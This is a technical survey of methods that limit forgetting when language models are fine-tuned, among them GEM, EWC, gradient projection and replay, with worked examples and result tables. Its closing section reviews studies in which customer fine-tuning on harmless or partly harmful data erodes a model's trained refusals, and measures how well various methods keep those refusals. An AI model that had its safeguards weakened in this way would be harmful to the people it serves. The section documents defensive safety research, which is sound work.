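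The extra gradient takes up as much memory as the model's weights, but with LoRA the gradients cover only the small trained matrices. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026) applied GEM and A-GEM to those matrices on a news classification task. It also tested I-GEM, a variant of GEM that uses iterative projections instead of solving the quadratic program exactly. I-GEM was as accurate as GEM and much faster, and it was more accurate than A-GEM, but the comparison still needs repeating with several random seeds.

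These formulas assume that the update is the corrected gradient times the learning rate. The Adam optimiser, which most people use for fine-tuning, also rescales each weight's gradient separately, and this can bring back the movement that the correction removed. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) therefore constrains both the gradient and Adam's update.

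### What a small memory can guarantee

The first tests of GEM gave strong results, but with a large memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on twenty tasks of rotated digits, with 1,000 examples per task and one pass through the data. Average final accuracy was 0.86 with GEM, 0.55 with EWC and 0.53 without protection. GEM also did slightly better than training on all the tasks in shuffled order (0.83), and its backward transfer was +0.05. However, the memory held 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training data. On CIFAR-100, where 5,120 examples were about a tenth of the data, cutting the memory to 200 images reduced GEM's accuracy from 0.654 to 0.487.

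A small memory weakens the protection because the condition concerns only the loss on the stored examples. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, derive a limit on the resulting error. With high probability, the inner product of the update direction with the true old gradient is at least

g̃ · g_k − Δ,

where g_k comes from the memory and Δ shrinks as the memory grows. When GEM corrects a conflict, it makes g̃ · g_k exactly zero, so there is no margin to absorb Δ. The old loss can then rise even though the memory loss stays constant to first order.

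Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's remedy, called memory strength, is to add a constant γ to every multiplier v_k after solving the dual problem. They used γ = 0.5 in all their main experiments. In the example with g = (3, 1), this raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.5 and changes g̃ to (1.5, 2.5). The old loss now falls by 0.1 per step instead of staying constant, while the new loss falls by 0.7 instead of 0.8. Memory strength therefore adds a little replay to GEM, and the user has to choose its weight, γ.

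Liu, Ye and colleagues describe memory strength slightly differently, as a lower limit on each multiplier. They argue that this limit amounts to requiring a positive margin, but with a single old task it creates a margin only when the conflict is mild. In the same example, the multiplier is already 1, so a lower limit of 0.5 changes nothing. In their experiments, memory strength still raised final accuracy by 1.85 points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated digits.

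Liu, Ye and colleagues also tried applying the condition to each layer separately. This rule is stricter than GEM's, because if the inner product is non-negative within every layer, the total must be non-negative too. On twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, it raised final accuracy from 73.6% to 75.2% and improved backward transfer from −1.4 points to about zero. Splitting the memory into two halves with a condition for each also helped, but splitting it into three parts did less well, probably because the conditions left too little freedom to learn. When they varied the settings to plot learning against forgetting, the split versions gave better trade-off curves than adjusting memory strength alone.

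### Forbidding movement in both directions

GEM blocks movement along an old gradient only if it would raise the old loss, while some related methods also block movement that would lower it. Suppose the new gradient is (1, 3) and the old one is again (−1, 1). Their inner product is +2, so GEM leaves the update alone and the old loss falls. The stricter methods remove the whole component along the old gradient, which leaves (2, 2), the same result as for (3, 1). The old loss then stays constant to first order, so the old task cannot benefit from the new training.

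One two-way method is orthogonal gradient descent, by Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. After each task, they take a sample of its examples and compute the gradient of the network's output score for the correct class. They convert these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_n and remove every one of those directions from later updates:

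g̃ = g − Σ (g · u_i) u_i.

They use the gradients of output scores because the gradient of the loss is nearly zero on examples the network already handles well. Such examples therefore contribute little to an average of loss gradients like g_ref. The empirical Fisher in EWC has the same weakness.

The gradients need far more storage than the examples they come from. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients in their digit experiments, and storing that many for a model with 7 billion weights would take 2.8 terabytes. The stored gradients also describe the network as it was at the end of the old task. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that the method resists forgetting in an idealised network whose output gradients do not change during training. They add that the change in these gradients matters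 in practice.

The digit experiments offer weak evidence of this. After training on five tasks with different pixel orders, accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with orthogonal gradient descent, 85.5% with A-GEM, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% without protection. A-GEM stores examples and recomputes their gradient at the current weights, which may explain its advantage on the oldest task. On the second task, orthogonal gradient descent was slightly more accurate than A-GEM, at 88.9% compared with 87.0%.

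Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) introduced gradient projection memory in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. This method instead protects directions in the inputs of each layer. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW·x = 0 for all old inputs x, the layer produces the same outputs for those inputs as before.

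Saha and colleagues run a sample of old examples through the network and collect the inputs that reach each layer. A singular value decomposition ranks directions by their share of these inputs' total squared size. The method keeps enough of the highest-ranked directions to reach a chosen share of the total and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the layer's gradient matrix G with G − GUUᵀ, so the update does not change the layer's output for inputs that lie in those directions. After each new task, it adds directions that U does not yet contain.

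This condition works for steps of any size because Wx is linear in W, whereas the conditions in GEM and orthogonal gradient descent depend on small steps. If U covers the old inputs completely in every layer, the network's outputs on them stay the same however far the weights move. The method also stores no old examples. But new tasks cannot use the protected directions. A layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, and a sample broad enough to represent a language model's pre-training might occupy most of them. Protecting fewer directions leaves more room to learn but allows the outputs on old inputs to change.

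### The two-weight example under GEM

In the earlier example with weights a and b, the old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²) and the new loss is ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²). Training starts at (0, 0), the only point where the old loss is zero. Every other point has a higher old loss, so the constraint, taken literally, forbids all learning.

The condition on gradients has the opposite problem at this point. The old gradient is (0, 0), so its inner product with any update is zero and GEM does not correct the first step. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step ends at (0.1, 0.1), where the old loss is 0.0505. The old gradient there is (1, 0.01) and conflicts with the new one, so GEM starts to correct the updates. If the later steps are very small, they follow the curve where the old loss stays at 0.0505, with b rising and a falling until no further movement along the curve can lower the new loss.

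| First step | End point (a, b) | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.001, 0.10) | 0.90 | 0.0005 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.054, 0.85) | 0.46 | 0.051 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.18, 0.96) | 0.34 | 0.20 |

In each row, GEM reaches the lowest new loss possible at that level of old loss. EWC would stop at the same points for suitable values of λ (about 1.8 for the middle row). But with GEM, the size of the first step determines how much the model learns and forgets, and nobody would normally choose a learning rate for that purpose. GEM also does nothing to undo the initial rise in the old loss, because it compares each step with the current weights instead of the original ones.

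Real fine-tuning is less extreme. A pre-trained model is rarely at an exact minimum of the loss on its reference data, so the old gradient is usually not zero at the start. With billions of weights, there are also likely to be many directions in which the old loss is almost flat, and GEM can use these even when they combine several weights. For example, if the old loss is 5(a − b)², the old loss and its gradient both stay at zero as a and b rise together. GEM therefore leaves the updates unchanged, and training reaches (1, 1), where both the old and new losses are zero, whereas diagonal EWC stopped at (0.091, 0.091).

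GEM also accounts for a slope in the old loss, which EWC omits. In the earlier variant, where the old loss has an extra term of 0.5b, EWC let that loss rise to 0.45. GEM corrects even the first step, from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0), and with very small steps after that it ends near (0.05, 0.07). The old loss rises by only 0.05, but the model learns little of the new task.

### Protecting the languages of multilingual BERT

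*Exploring Fine-tuning Techniques for Pre-trained Cross-lingual Models via Continual Learning* (Liu, Winata and colleagues, 2020) is an early application of GEM to a pre-trained language model. The model, multilingual BERT, had learned to fill in masked words in many languages. After it is fine-tuned to label parts of speech in English sentences, it can also label words in Spanish or Greek without labelled examples in those languages. The researchers suspected that English fine-tuning damages the shared representation of languages that makes this transfer possible.

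There is no direct measure of that shared representation, so they used two substitutes as the old task. One was filling in masked words in English Wikipedia text. The other was retrieval, or finding the English translation of a foreign sentence in a large collection, using translated sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They compared GEM with joint training, which adds the loss on the same substitute task to the training loss, as replay does.

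In the table, perplexity measures how well the model fills in masked English words. A perplexity of 10.7 means the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about one in eleven. Retrieval is the percentage of Spanish sentences for which the model's first choice is the correct translation. Tagging is the average accuracy in Spanish, French, Greek and Russian after training on English labels only.

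| Method | English perplexity | Retrieval | Tagging in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7 | 56.3 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 216.8 | 37.7 | 85.4 |
| Lower layers frozen | 95.2 | 38.2 | 85.9 |
| Joint training on masked words | 9.5 | 35.9 | 84.0 |
| Joint training on retrieval | 121.5 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| GEM on masked words | 13.0 | 42.9 | 86.8 |
| GEM on retrieval | 252.9 | 63.7 | 86.8 |
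| GEM on both | 12.2 | 64.3 | 87.0 |

Plain fine-tuning also seriously damaged retrieval in languages other than Spanish. The published version of the paper, *Preserving Cross-Linguality of Pre-trained Models via Continual Learning* (Liu, Winata and colleagues, 2021), reports that retrieval fell from 53.9% to 34.1% for French and from 35.7% to 15.1% for Greek.

When the old task was predicting masked words, GEM prevented about 93% of the rise in that task's loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. But it prevented only about 28% of the fall in Spanish retrieval and 30% of the fall in Italian. A practitioner who monitored only the masked-word loss would have wrongly concluded that the model had kept nearly all its abilities.

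Protecting retrieval alone had the reverse effect, raising retrieval above its original level but leaving perplexity worse than after plain fine-tuning. GEM's basic correction only prevents the old loss from rising, so an improvement this large probably had another cause, perhaps a positive memory strength. Retrieval also improved in Italian, from 44.8% to 63.6%, although the tagging experiment did not target that language.

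These results make it doubtful that either substitute task measures the abilities tagging depends on. GEM on masked words and GEM on retrieval gave the same tagging accuracy, 86.8%, even though one model had a perplexity of 13 and the other 253. Joint training did best on whichever substitute it included, but its tagging was worse than plain fine-tuning's. Liu, Winata and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the substitute task instead of preserving the underlying ability. This explanation fits the difference between the methods, since joint training keeps lowering the substitute's loss, while GEM corrects an update mainly when it would raise that loss.

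GEM's 1.4-point gain in tagging was statistically significant, but preserved knowledge of other languages may not explain all of it. Accuracy on English tagging also rose, from 96.2% to 97.4%, so the constraint may have reduced overfitting. Results on a second task, recognising names of people and places, better support the preserved-knowledge explanation. There, GEM on masked words raised the average score in other languages from 74.0 to 75.2 and left the English score unchanged. However, the comparison has only one result per method rather than a trade-off curve.

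Adding more languages to the memory improved the model's prediction of masked words but not its tagging in other languages. With masked text in all five languages, Spanish perplexity was 4.2, compared with 6.6 for English text alone and 3.5 in the original model. But average tagging accuracy in the other languages fell from 86.8% to 86.5%. Liu, Winata and colleagues suspect that the wider constraint made the model concentrate on predicting words within each language, which does not necessarily preserve the connections between languages.

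## Why an ability can be lost although the gradient constraint holds

GEM's condition holds only for the stored examples and for very small steps. Ma and colleagues tested how much protection the condition gives in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the Mistral model and a Qwen model of similar size on the sentiment-code task described earlier, with the letters A and B as codes. They corrected any training step that conflicted with the gradient of the old loss. All 8,192 steps, over 64 runs, satisfied the constraint within numerical tolerance. Yet the Mistral model kept only about 4% of the old answers it had given correctly before training, hardly more than without the correction. Qwen kept nearly all of its old answers with or without the correction, so its results reveal little about whether the correction helps.

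### Four parts of the change in old loss

Let L be the loss on the ability to be protected and Q the loss on the reference data. At step t the weights are θ_t and the step actually taken is u_t. The constraint uses h_t, a gradient of Q that may be several steps old. Ma and colleagues split the total change in old loss exactly:

L(θ_T) − L(θ_0) = Σ [h_t · u_t + (∇L(θ_t) − ∇Q(θ_t)) · u_t + (∇Q(θ_t) − h_t) · u_t + r_t].

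The first term is the change predicted by the stored gradient, and GEM's projection keeps it at or below zero. The second, mismatch, arises when the reference data do not represent the ability perfectly. The third, staleness, arises because the weights have moved since the gradient was computed. These three terms add up to the first-order change in L. The remainder, r_t, is the difference between that estimate and the true change over a finite step. In the two-weight example, the rise in old loss at GEM's first step came entirely from the remainder, because the old gradient there was zero.

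The constraint puts no limit on the last three terms. Ma and colleagues measured all four terms on 12 old examples that were not in the reference data. The table gives sums over 128 steps for Mistral, averaged over eight runs. It also gives the share of 23 old prompts that the model still answered correctly at the end.

| Protection | Stored gradient | Mismatch | Staleness | Remainder | Total change in loss | Old answers kept |
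|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.42 | −0.04 | +0.84 | +0.33 | +1.56 | 3.3% |
| Constraint, 12 examples, gradient renewed every 8 steps | −2.10 | +0.33 | +1.94 | +0.47 | +0.64 | 3.8% |
| Constraint, 12 examples, renewed every step | −0.52 | +0.46 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.27 | 3.8% |
| Constraint, 48 examples, renewed every step | −0.60 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.02 | 4.3% |
| 10% replay | −6.74 | +0.28 | +3.74 | +1.16 | −1.56 | 98.4% |

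Recomputing the gradient at every step removed staleness, but mismatch and the remainder, which includes numerical error as well as the effect of curvature, still raised the loss. Replay had more staleness and a larger remainder than unprotected training, but it lowered the old loss directly by more than enough to offset both. With plain gradient descent, adding λ times the old gradient g to an update lowers the old loss, to first order, by a further ηλ‖g‖². GEM's basic correction aims only to make the first-order change zero, so it provides no reduction to offset staleness, mismatch and the remainder.

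### A loss that grows while every inner product is zero

Staleness and the remainder can do unlimited damage even when the reference data are perfect. Ma and colleagues prove this for two weights and the loss L = Q = ½‖θ‖², whose gradient at any point is θ itself. Suppose training computes the old gradient at θ = h and reuses it for r steps. Each proposed step has one part along h, which would raise the old loss, and another part of length a‖h‖ at right angles to h. The projection removes the first part and leaves the second, whose inner product with h is exactly zero. After j such steps, Pythagoras' theorem gives

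L = ½‖h‖²(1 + j²a²).

One block of r steps therefore multiplies the loss by 1 + r²a². With a = 0.1 and r = 8, the factor is 1.64. If training recomputes the gradient before each of the eight steps, the factor is 1.01⁸, or about 1.08. Starting from a loss of 1, a block with a stale gradient adds 0.64, of which staleness causes 0.56 and the remainder causes 0.08. After ten blocks, the loss is about 141 times its starting value with stale gradients and 2.2 times with fresh ones.

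Ma and colleagues give a similar construction in which a two-option classifier's answer changes. At first, the correct option's output score is 0.5 higher than the other's. After eight steps with a = 0.2, all with zero inner products, it is 0.78 lower.

The growth does have an upper limit if the curvature of the old loss never exceeds some value β. With perfect reference data and an exact projection, the loss can rise by at most

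(βr/2) Σ ‖u_t‖².

Doubling the refresh interval r doubles this limit. This matters for methods that reuse gradients to save computation, such as the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which renews them every K steps. Taking twice as many steps of half the length halves the limit. The quadratic example reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter general guarantee is possible under these assumptions.

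Real training also shows staleness. In one Mistral run, the projection reduced a step's inner product with the stored gradient to almost zero (about 3 × 10⁻⁹), but the same step's inner product with a fresh gradient on the same examples was 0.11. Across all three models in that study, 505 of 609 sampled corrections still conflicted with the fresh gradient. Every sample came from the end of a refresh interval, when the stored gradient was seven steps old, so the average step was probably less affected.

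A first-order estimate that is accurate at one point in training is also a poor predictor of a whole run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer for individual facts, in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their first-order estimates of how small, deliberate weight changes would alter these leads had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects. But five predictions of forgetting based on these estimates failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the estimates. These runs used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the effect of a change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

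Su and Zhang found a limit on forgetting that held in all 112 of their test conditions. The limit accounts for changes in the first-order coefficients during training and covers only facts whose lead is larger than those changes. A simpler version covered most facts but failed in 14 conditions. It treats the coefficients as fixed, which is much the same mistake as relying on a stale gradient.

### Correcting the gradient or Adam's step

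Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second, so the size of a step depends more on how consistent the gradients are than on how large they are.

A small but persistent gradient can therefore cause full-sized steps. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found this in the weights that produce output scores for tokens missing from the new data. Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, and raising that constant for these weights alone removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings.

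Adam can bring back movement that GEM removed. In the earlier example, GEM changed the new gradient from (3, 1) to (2, 2) because it conflicted with the old gradient, (−1, 1). Suppose Adam then divides the first component by 1 and the second by 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (−0.2, −0.05), and the predicted change in old loss is +0.15 instead of 0. Projecting Adam's step rather than the gradient would make the predicted change zero.

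*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that networks learning a series of games forgot earlier ones when projected gradients passed through Adam, so it moves the projection to after Adam. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this forgetting happens. If a method halves every gradient along a protected direction, both Adam's average gradient and its divisor halve, and the step stays the same. The cancellation is exact only when the direction coincides with a single weight, but in the paper's language model of 256 million weights, step sizes along protected directions grew 2.14-fold, close to the predicted factor of 2.

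Hu and colleagues used the projected gradient for Adam's first moment and the original gradient for the second. On a sequence of eight text domains, their forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with this split version. On a harder sequence with more overlap between domains, the split version did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2). When they also adapted the strength of the projection to the overlap, the score fell to 9.4.

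Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) compared projection before and after Adam in *Towards Continual Learning*. They protected the leading 99% of directions in each weight matrix of a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model and trained it for 60 steps on eight examples. When they projected before Adam, 69% of the total weight change still entered the protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72. When they projected after Adam, none of the change entered those directions, and the loss rose by 0.13. Without protection, the loss rose by 13.0. Projecting both before and after Adam also kept the protected directions unchanged, but the loss rose by 3.28, so leakage into those directions cannot be the only cause of damage.

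Ma and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. In further Mistral runs, they used 48 reference examples, 12 each for facts, answer formats, other languages and arithmetic, and recomputed the gradients at every step. They applied either one constraint on the average gradient or four separate constraints, before or after Adam. The independent prompts are two sets of 60 new prompts that the model answered correctly before training.

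| Protection | Original 23 old prompts | Independent prompts | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 3.6 | 92.4 |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.6 | 93.2 |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| 10% replay | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

Applying the correction after Adam instead of before it lowered the score by 58 points on the original prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 69) and by 52 points on the independent ones (27 to 77), averaged over the settings with one and four constraints. The lower new-task score with four constraints and the correction before Adam is mostly due to one of the eight runs, which reached only 61%.

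The constraint protects the old task better when applied before Adam, most likely because the correction then enters Adam's running averages and influences later steps. A correction made after Adam leaves those averages full of new-task gradients, so each step begins in much the same harmful direction, and the projection removes only one component from a step in about 42 million trainable weights. Two further measurements fit this explanation. Over a whole run, the old loss averaged 0.16 below its starting value with one constraint before Adam and 0.31 above it with the same constraint after Adam. But when Ma and colleagues took single steps from identical weights and optimiser states, the two placements changed the old loss by similar amounts (−0.012 before Adam and −0.015 after). The advantage therefore seems to build up over many steps.

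The conflict with Chavan and colleagues may arise because the two methods protect different things. Chavan and colleagues forbid all movement in a very large set of directions, so any leakage defeats the purpose. Ma and colleagues forbid only movement that raises an average loss, of which they use either one or four. With this kind of constraint, the correction works better as a recurring push towards the old task than as an exact limit on each step. It then behaves rather like replay, which also did well here. In earlier runs, training mixes with 2, 5, 10 and 20% old examples preserved 84, 97, 98 and 99% of the original answers, respectively.

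### Other prompts and flipped answers

One constraint applied before Adam did as well as replay on the original prompts, but on the independent prompts it retained only 54.6%, compared with 74.0% for replay. An answer to the independent prompts counted only if it matched exactly and then stopped. If any answer with the right content counts, replay rises to about 89%, while the constraint stays at 54.6%. So more than half of replay's apparent loss was in the form of its answers, while the constraint's loss was in the content.

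Most wrong answers were sentiment labels from the new task. Without protection, 838 of 960 answers to the independent prompts were just "A" or "B". Applying the constraint before Adam reduced this to 348, and replay reduced it to 8. In one run, the model computed 101 + 13 correctly after 32 steps but replied "B" after 64. It may still be able to do the arithmetic, but it no longer gives the user the sum.

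When the new task did not encourage such short codes, the model with replay scored lower than the unprotected model on the independent prompts. The scores were 90.4% and 99.4% after training to describe sentiment in full sentences, and 75.2% and 97.9% after training to extract data into a structured format. Replay still helped on the original 23 prompts in both cases. Each comparison has only four runs, and most of the difference in the sentiment comparison came from a single run. But the results show that replaying a narrow set of old examples can itself disturb abilities outside that set.

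A stable average loss does not guarantee stable answers. In the first table, the constraint with 48 examples and a fresh gradient kept the measured old loss almost unchanged (−0.02), but the model retained only 4.3% of its answers. This is partly because the measured loss covered too few examples, since the loss on a broader set of 96 old examples rose by 0.32. Averaging also hides lost answers, because an improvement on one question can offset a decline on another. Suppose a model gives the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.55 and 0.80. If these change to 0.45 and 0.98, the average loss stays at 0.41, but the first answer is now wrong.

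Average loss can hide even more errors than average accuracy, the measure Harmon and colleagues objected to, because extra confidence in an answer that was already right can offset an error elsewhere. Longer answers are more fragile because a single changed token can alter everything after it. According to Ma and colleagues, a model that always picks the most probable token is guaranteed to produce the same output if, at every position, each output score changes by less than half the correct token's lead over the next-highest score. A constraint on an average gradient does not enforce this condition.

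### Damage and recovery during training

The two methods that finished at 97.8% on the original prompts differed widely in accuracy during training. With one constraint before Adam, accuracy fell to 29.9% after 16 steps and was only 37.0% after 64. With replay, it was 91.3% and 95.1% at the same points. Someone who stopped training halfway, perhaps because performance on the new task was already good enough, would have found the first method far worse.

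*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) named this pattern of sharp forgetting and later recovery the stability gap. Researchers had missed it because they usually tested networks only at the end of each task, and testing after every update revealed it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes the gap from final forgetting and reduces the gap by introducing the new task's examples gradually.

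The timing of replay can also have an effect that final accuracy doesn't show. Ma and colleagues gave Mistral the same 228 old examples either throughout training or only in its second half. Final accuracy on the original prompts was almost equal, at 98.4% and 97.8%. But with delayed replay, the old loss rose during training by up to 1.0 per token, averaged over the runs, while with evenly spread replay it did not exceed its starting value at any measured point.

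A model can also switch between right and wrong answers to individual questions during fine-tuning, without a lasting trend. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight versions of each model during fine-tuning. For up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark, some saved version answered correctly but the final one answered wrongly. A single test at the end can therefore miss both temporary damage and abilities that the model gained and then lost.

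### Three tasks in a row

Ma and colleagues also trained one Mistral adapter on news classification, then sentiment, then data extraction, with 512 examples per task. The GEM version used one constraint per earlier task, computed from fresh gradients and applied before Adam. The EWC version penalised changes to the two LoRA matrices separately. CLoRA and OPLoRA instead restrict the directions in which the adapter can change the model. CLoRA penalises randomly chosen directions, and OPLoRA excludes the leading directions of the original weight matrices. The middle columns give the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it and at the end of training.

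| Protection | News | Sentiment | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 → 55.5 | 95.3 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| EWC on the adapter | 82.0 → 53.9 | 93.8 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| CLoRA | 82.8 → 50.0 | 93.8 → 91.4 | −17.6 |
| OPLoRA | 85.9 → 74.2 | 93.0 → 70.3 | −17.2 |
| GEM | 82.0 → 68.8 | 95.3 → 77.3 | −15.6 |
| 10% replay | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 | −1.2 |

Only replay preserved both earlier tasks. GEM reduced forgetting of the news task but not of sentiment, although all its stored gradients satisfied the constraints. OPLoRA kept its protected directions unchanged to within numerical error, but those directions describe the model before it learned any of the three tasks, so there was no reason to expect them to contain what it later learned about news or sentiment. The forgetting was also more than a change of format, since 83 of the unprotected model's 85 errors on the earlier tasks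 were valid but incorrect labels.

The ranking of the methods below replay is much less certain. Each method had only two runs, in one task order, with 64 test questions per task and small rank-16 adapters. In one unprotected run, the number of correct news answers fell from 54 to 51, and in the other from 51 to 20. OPLoRA's backward transfer was −24.2 in one run and −10.2 in the other. Ma and colleagues also fixed the EWC penalty strength at 10 without tuning it, so EWC may have shown no benefit only because the penalty was too weak.

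## Keeping safety behaviour when a model is fine-tuned for a user

Some AI companies train a model to refuse harmful requests, then let customers fine-tune it on their own data. The customer uploads a few thousand examples of a task, and the company trains the model on them and hosts the result. This fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this happens even with harmless, commonly used training data, although harmful data weakens refusals more.

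Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model on 100 everyday instructions with answers, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, so some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage that gentler training would have avoided.

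Losing refusals during fine-tuning is horizontal forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. Unlike most abilities from pre-training, refusals come from data that the company still has. It can store examples to replay or to constrain gradients, and it can estimate Fisher values on the behaviour it wants to protect. The starting weights should also be near a minimum of the loss on that data, as EWC's derivation assumes.

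### Harmless customer data

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six continual-learning methods in this setting. They first trained the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 on 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful, with refusals as the target answers, and half only looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or programming in Python.

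DER, A-GEM and refresh learning used a memory of harmful prompts paired with refusals, 5% the size of the task data. Refresh learning is replay with a deliberate unlearning step before each update. EWC, learning without forgetting and MagMax used no stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting held the last layer's internal values steady on the customer's inputs, whereas the original method held output probabilities steady. MagMax merged models after training by taking each weight from the model in which it had changed more from the base model.

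The ASR figures are averages over three collections of harmful prompts, with another language model as the judge.

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
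| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

All three methods with a memory of refusals kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. They lowered mathematics scores by 2 to 3 points, but the test had only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The differences between the methods' mathematics scores are too small to rank them.

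EWC did badly on mathematics, where it left the ASR at 44.8%, and on code, where it cut the score by more than half. Alssum and colleagues attribute the drop in the code score to EWC's known difficulty in balancing old and new tasks, but they give no value for λ and don't report tuning it. A single untuned λ could explain both results if it made the penalty too weak for mathematics and too strong for code.

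Refusals may also need an unusually large λ. The empirical Fisher gives little weight to confident answers, so EWC may barely protect confident refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher on refusals and found that safety training had reduced its largest values about a hundredfold in most layers.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher value in one of the last layer's matrices rose 11-fold. Guo, Chen and colleagues interpret this rise as the process that makes refusals fragile. But a model that assigns lower probability to its refusals after fine-tuning would also have larger gradients on them, so the rise may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

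A-GEM's success is surprising given its weak results in Ma and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that refusals resemble one another, so a correction computed from a few stored refusals can protect many others. Ma and colleagues were instead trying to preserve separate facts and calculations, each with its own answer.

A-GEM also recomputes the gradient on stored refusals at every step, which matters because a check at the start of training can be misleading. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients in the original model were least similar to those of harmful data. Training on them still raised the ASR to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*: even if the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety,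 the curvature of the new loss can bend later updates into them.

The sentiment results are weak evidence about protection, because plain SFT raised the ASR to only 6.2%. A model trained to reply with a sentiment label might also give one in response to a harmful request, as the Mistral model in the study by Ma and colleagues did with unrelated questions. A judge would count such a reply as safe even though the model had not refused the request.

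### When some of the data is harmful

Customers may upload harmful examples, deliberately or by accident. Training on these examples directly rewards the behaviour that the company trained the model to avoid, which adds to the problem of forgetting. Alssum and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the mathematics data with harmful examples. They also tested Lisa, an existing safety method that alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data.

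| Method | ASR, no harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | – | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

A-GEM does little to reverse any harm that its correction misses, which matters more when the new data push the model strongly towards harmful answers. DER, by contrast, keeps moving the model's outputs on the stored prompts back towards refusals.

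Learning without forgetting does not store examples of refusals. On the harmful inputs in the customer's data, its penalty discourages changes to the internal values that lead to a refusal, while the new loss trains the model to answer. With enough such examples, the new loss evidently outweighs the penalty.

However, the figures for learning without forgetting at 10% harmful data are doubtful. In the main results, its ASR on the three tasks is 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% with both clean data and 10% harmful data, and its mathematics and sentiment scores are also identical. Two separate sets of runs are unlikely to match exactly, so a copying error is likely. The separate comparison of different shares of harmful data gives 2.8% for clean mathematics data, which does not settle which runs the repeated figures came from. The method may therefore already start to fail at 10%.

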